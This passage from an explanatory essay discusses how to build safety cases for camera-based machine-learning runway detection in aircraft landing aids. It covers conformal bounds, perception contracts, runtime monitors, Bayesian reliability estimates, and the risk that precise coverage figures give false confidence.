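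AMLAS includes shadow deployment, a testing method in which the new system runs in real conditions while the crew continues to use the existing equipment. This could produce more suitable data, because the recordings would come from the airline's own airports, aircraft and weather. They wouldn't show how the flight path changes once pilots follow the new display, so the airline would also need some approaches flown with it. The AMLAS verification set can't replace the data from these flights, because testers choose its cases to try to make the model fail.

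Independence is easy to document, but the way data are split or reused can easily compromise it. Valentin and colleagues, who developed the check on the runway's corners, divided LARD's images at random between training and validation. Their accuracy figures therefore mostly measure performance on runways that were also in the training data. In *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT*, Gomez, Griggio and colleagues built monitors for a simulated self-driving car that combines satellite and camera positioning. They tuned the monitors' settings on some of their test scenarios, so results on those scenarios are not independent evidence.

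### From the detector to the position

A bound that is too wide on 5% of good approaches would cause 50 unnecessary warnings per 1,000 landings. Zouzou and colleagues report their margins in pixels and don't compare them with an alert limit, so their study can't show whether a pilot could act on the result. Gomez and colleagues make this kind of comparison for the car. Their software stops using the satellite position if its protection level is too large relative to the width of the road.

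The sequential method of Andéol and colleagues can include missed detections in calibration, but the runway-box study leaves them out. A landing system can also reduce their effect. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a system in which a conventional tracker follows the runway's corners from image to image. Because the runway is still there, the tracker can keep following it through a few images in which the network finds nothing, but it can't help if the network initially mistook a taxiway for the runway.

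AMLAS gives another example of combining images, in which a pedestrian detector should be right on 80% of images and takes a majority vote over several. With five images and independent errors, the vote would be right 94% of the time. If the detector were always either right on all five or wrong on all five, the vote would be right only 80% of the time. Using one score per landing approach avoids the need to assume that errors on its images are independent.

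The published bounds on separate stages can't yet be combined into a useful guarantee. The runway box has a guarantee of 70%, so adding a 95% bound on the corners would leave a combined guarantee of only 65%. Even that would require calibrating the corner bound on crops from the real detector, whereas Valentin and colleagues used only crops that contained the whole runway.

### Does the aircraft stay safe while the bound holds?

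The closest published evidence for a landing comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*. A perception contract is a limit on the camera system's error that can vary with the aircraft's true position. Their simulated aircraft starts 2.3 km from the touchdown point on a 3° slope and has to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. The method works like this:

1. Sample many positions and lighting conditions. From these, estimate the system's typical output at each position and a radius around it that contains at least 91% of the outputs.
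2. Calculate every path the aircraft could take if each output can be anywhere within that radius.
3. If some paths leave the boxes, divide the starting positions into smaller groups, remove difficult lighting conditions and repeat.

After 12 rounds, all the calculated paths stayed inside the boxes. The method had excluded very dim and very bright light, as well as some cases in normal ambient light where sun glare hid the runway's key points. The exclusions were justified, since eight of ten simulated landings in the excluded conditions failed.

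The safety proof requires every output to stay within the contract, but only 92.4% of the sampled outputs did. In 30 simulated landings under the accepted conditions, about 410 of 30,000 outputs fell outside the contract, or about 14 per landing. All 30 landings were safe, although one left the calculated set of paths. Thirty safe landings alone would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 10%.

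Li and colleagues show that the aircraft is safe while the bound holds, but only for one simulated aircraft with an automatic controller. They don't show that the bound holds for a whole landing. They also fit the contract and measure its conformance on the same samples, although their formula for sampling error assumes a contract fixed in advance. A conformal bound would solve both problems if it used one score per landing and were calibrated on landings not used to fit the contract. For an aid that advises a pilot, the calculation would also have to include the pilot's delays and mistakes.

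### Catching a failure in time

The landing system in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* checks the network's confidence and the geometry of the corners, and compares the network's output with estimates from the ILS and from satellite and inertial navigation. But if the airline wants the camera as a backup for when satellite signals are jammed, the satellite comparison will be unavailable when the crew needs the camera most. The operating-conditions monitor of Dario and colleagues has the same weakness, because it needs the aircraft's position from a separate sensor such as GPS.

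The monitor's software also needs checking. The corner check by Valentin and colleagues should reject an estimate when its discrepancy is large, but the published pseudocode rejects it when the probability density of the discrepancy is above a threshold. With four corners, a monitor built from this pseudocode would reject the most consistent estimates and accept the least consistent ones. The error in the pseudocode is probably a slip, because the rest of the paper describes the correct rule.

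Gomez and colleagues provide a useful design for the fallback. Their software blocks a position source that fails its checks, continues with the other, and raises an alarm if both fail. However, it reacts to a frozen image only after two seconds and to an unresponsive camera only after ten. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second would travel 140 metres in two seconds and 700 metres in ten.

The pilot needs time as well. On a 3° descent at that speed, the aircraft loses about 3.7 metres of height per second. Suppose the software needs three seconds to confirm a fault and the pilot needs three more to react. If the fault begins at 200 feet, the aircraft will be at about 128 feet when the pilot first moves the controls, and it will still be descending.

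These delays are invented, and real ones would have to come from simulator trials in which pilots don't know when a fault will occur. AMLAS requires engineers to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and the trials should also test for it. The flight-test alert study can't supply this evidence because its simulated pilot never reacts.

AMLAS requires engineers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, but a conformal bound also needs new scores. If only the network has changed, engineers can compute these by running the stored calibration images through the new version, as long as they didn't use those images for training or for choosing between versions. This avoids new flights, but it isn't enough if the network's output influenced the original flight paths. A new camera or a different camera position requires new recordings.

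### What each kind of evidence can establish

Conformal calibration is only one of several kinds of evidence that the case needs.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal calibration | How wide a bound must be to hold with a chosen probability | Exchangeable calibration and future cases |
| Testing | How often a fixed system violates a fixed requirement | Test cases that represent later use |
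| Formal verification | That a property holds for every case in a defined set | An accurate mathematical model and a relevant property |
| Bayesian reliability estimate | How probable different failure rates are, given tests and earlier knowledge | A justified starting belief |

Formal verification gives the strongest conclusion, but often about a narrow question. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof covering tiny changes to the pixels of one image is little evidence of how a network performs in rain. Proofs are more useful when the inputs have a clear physical meaning. For example, engineers used formal methods to show that the alert regions were consistent in a network that advises drones how to steer to avoid collisions.

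For cameras, a practical approach is to combine the two kinds of evidence. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes conformal bounds as an "interface" between neural perception and formal analysis. Geng and colleagues later used this approach for their racing car. The final guarantee is still probabilistic because the bound can fail.

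A Bayesian estimate can use knowledge from outside the test. If engineers give their prior knowledge the weight of 9,000 failure-free approaches and then record 1,000 more, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, compared with 0.30% from a binomial test on the 1,000 recorded approaches alone. Nine tenths of the evidence comes from the prior knowledge, so the assurance case must justify it as carefully as the test.

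Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, propose a way to obtain such knowledge for networks that classify inputs. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate how often inputs in real use will fall in each cell and how often the network will be wrong there. They multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products across all cells.

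Suppose 90% of approaches are clear, with a 0.1% failure rate, and 10% are hazy, with a 3% failure rate. The overall failure rate is then 0.39%. An airline with haze on 20% of its approaches could calculate its own rate as 0.68% without new tests. A conformal bound can also be adjusted for a new mix by weighting the calibration errors, but the cell method shows directly which conditions cause most of the failures.

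The method needs more assumptions than conformal prediction does. For example, it treats the estimates for different cells as independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. It also needs a way to determine the correct answer in cells without labelled data. Images have too many cells to test them all, so the researchers compress the images and test only a sample of small regions. Their reliability argument covers classification but not localization, which is the main task of a landing aid.

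These methods don't necessarily explain why a network gives the right answer. In their interpretability study, Valentin and colleagues argue that a test set may not distinguish a network that has learned the runway's geometry from one that relies on coincidences in the images. They broke a network's internal values into 512 recurring patterns. They classed the patterns that appeared consistently across four image sources as relevant to the task, and the rest as visual style. The network's output depended almost entirely on the relevant patterns.

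They also built a monitor from 34 of these patterns to check whether the network had found enough useful features in an image. On an artificial test set, the monitor scored 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. This evidence complements a conformal bound because it could reveal a network that does well in calibration for the wrong reasons. But all four image sources are simulators or satellite imagery, so a pattern consistent across them could still fail on images from a real camera.

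### Does a precise figure give false confidence?

Critics say safety cases can create a false sense of assurance because a good case is very difficult to write and review. A coverage figure could make this worse, because a reader who sees "99%" may take it as the probability that the landing is safe, when it describes only how often an error stays within a bound.

The figure also doesn't measure doubts elsewhere in the argument. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of the ten premises. If they don't know how their doubts are related, their confidence that all ten are true could be as low as 50%. With 99% confidence in each, it could be as low as 90%. Increasing the bound's coverage from 99% to 99.9% wouldn't raise either minimum.

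Precise figures can also contain ordinary mistakes. In Dong and colleagues' simplest example, the estimated failure probability is 0.4891% and its upper confidence limit is 0.4899%, which suggests almost no uncertainty. But the variance they list implies a limit of about 0.88%, unless the column labelled variance actually contains standard deviations.

That example also supports the usual reply to the objection, which is that explicit figures and assumptions can be checked. Dong and colleagues published enough detail for a reader to find the discrepancy. Li and colleagues state that 92.4% of outputs satisfied their contract, so a reader can see that the proof's condition isn't met. A case that said only that experts considered the system reliable would give a reader much less to check. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* extends such checks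 by updating the confidence in an argument while the system is in use.

The reply works well for common problems but less well for rare ones. An airline that records the true position after each flight will soon notice if a 1% miss rate has become 10%. But if the software chooses the wrong runway once in 100,000 approaches, there is about a 90% chance that this won't happen in the first 10,000. So even a clearly stated assumption can be practically impossible to test before the system enters service.

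A coverage figure is still better than a vague assurance, provided it comes with its conditions. For the example at the start of this section, a fair statement would be: "With 95% confidence, the sideways error stays within 38 metres on at least 99% of clear daytime approaches to these 12 airports, using this camera and this software version." The airline needs new evidence before it can extend the statement to a thirteenth airport.
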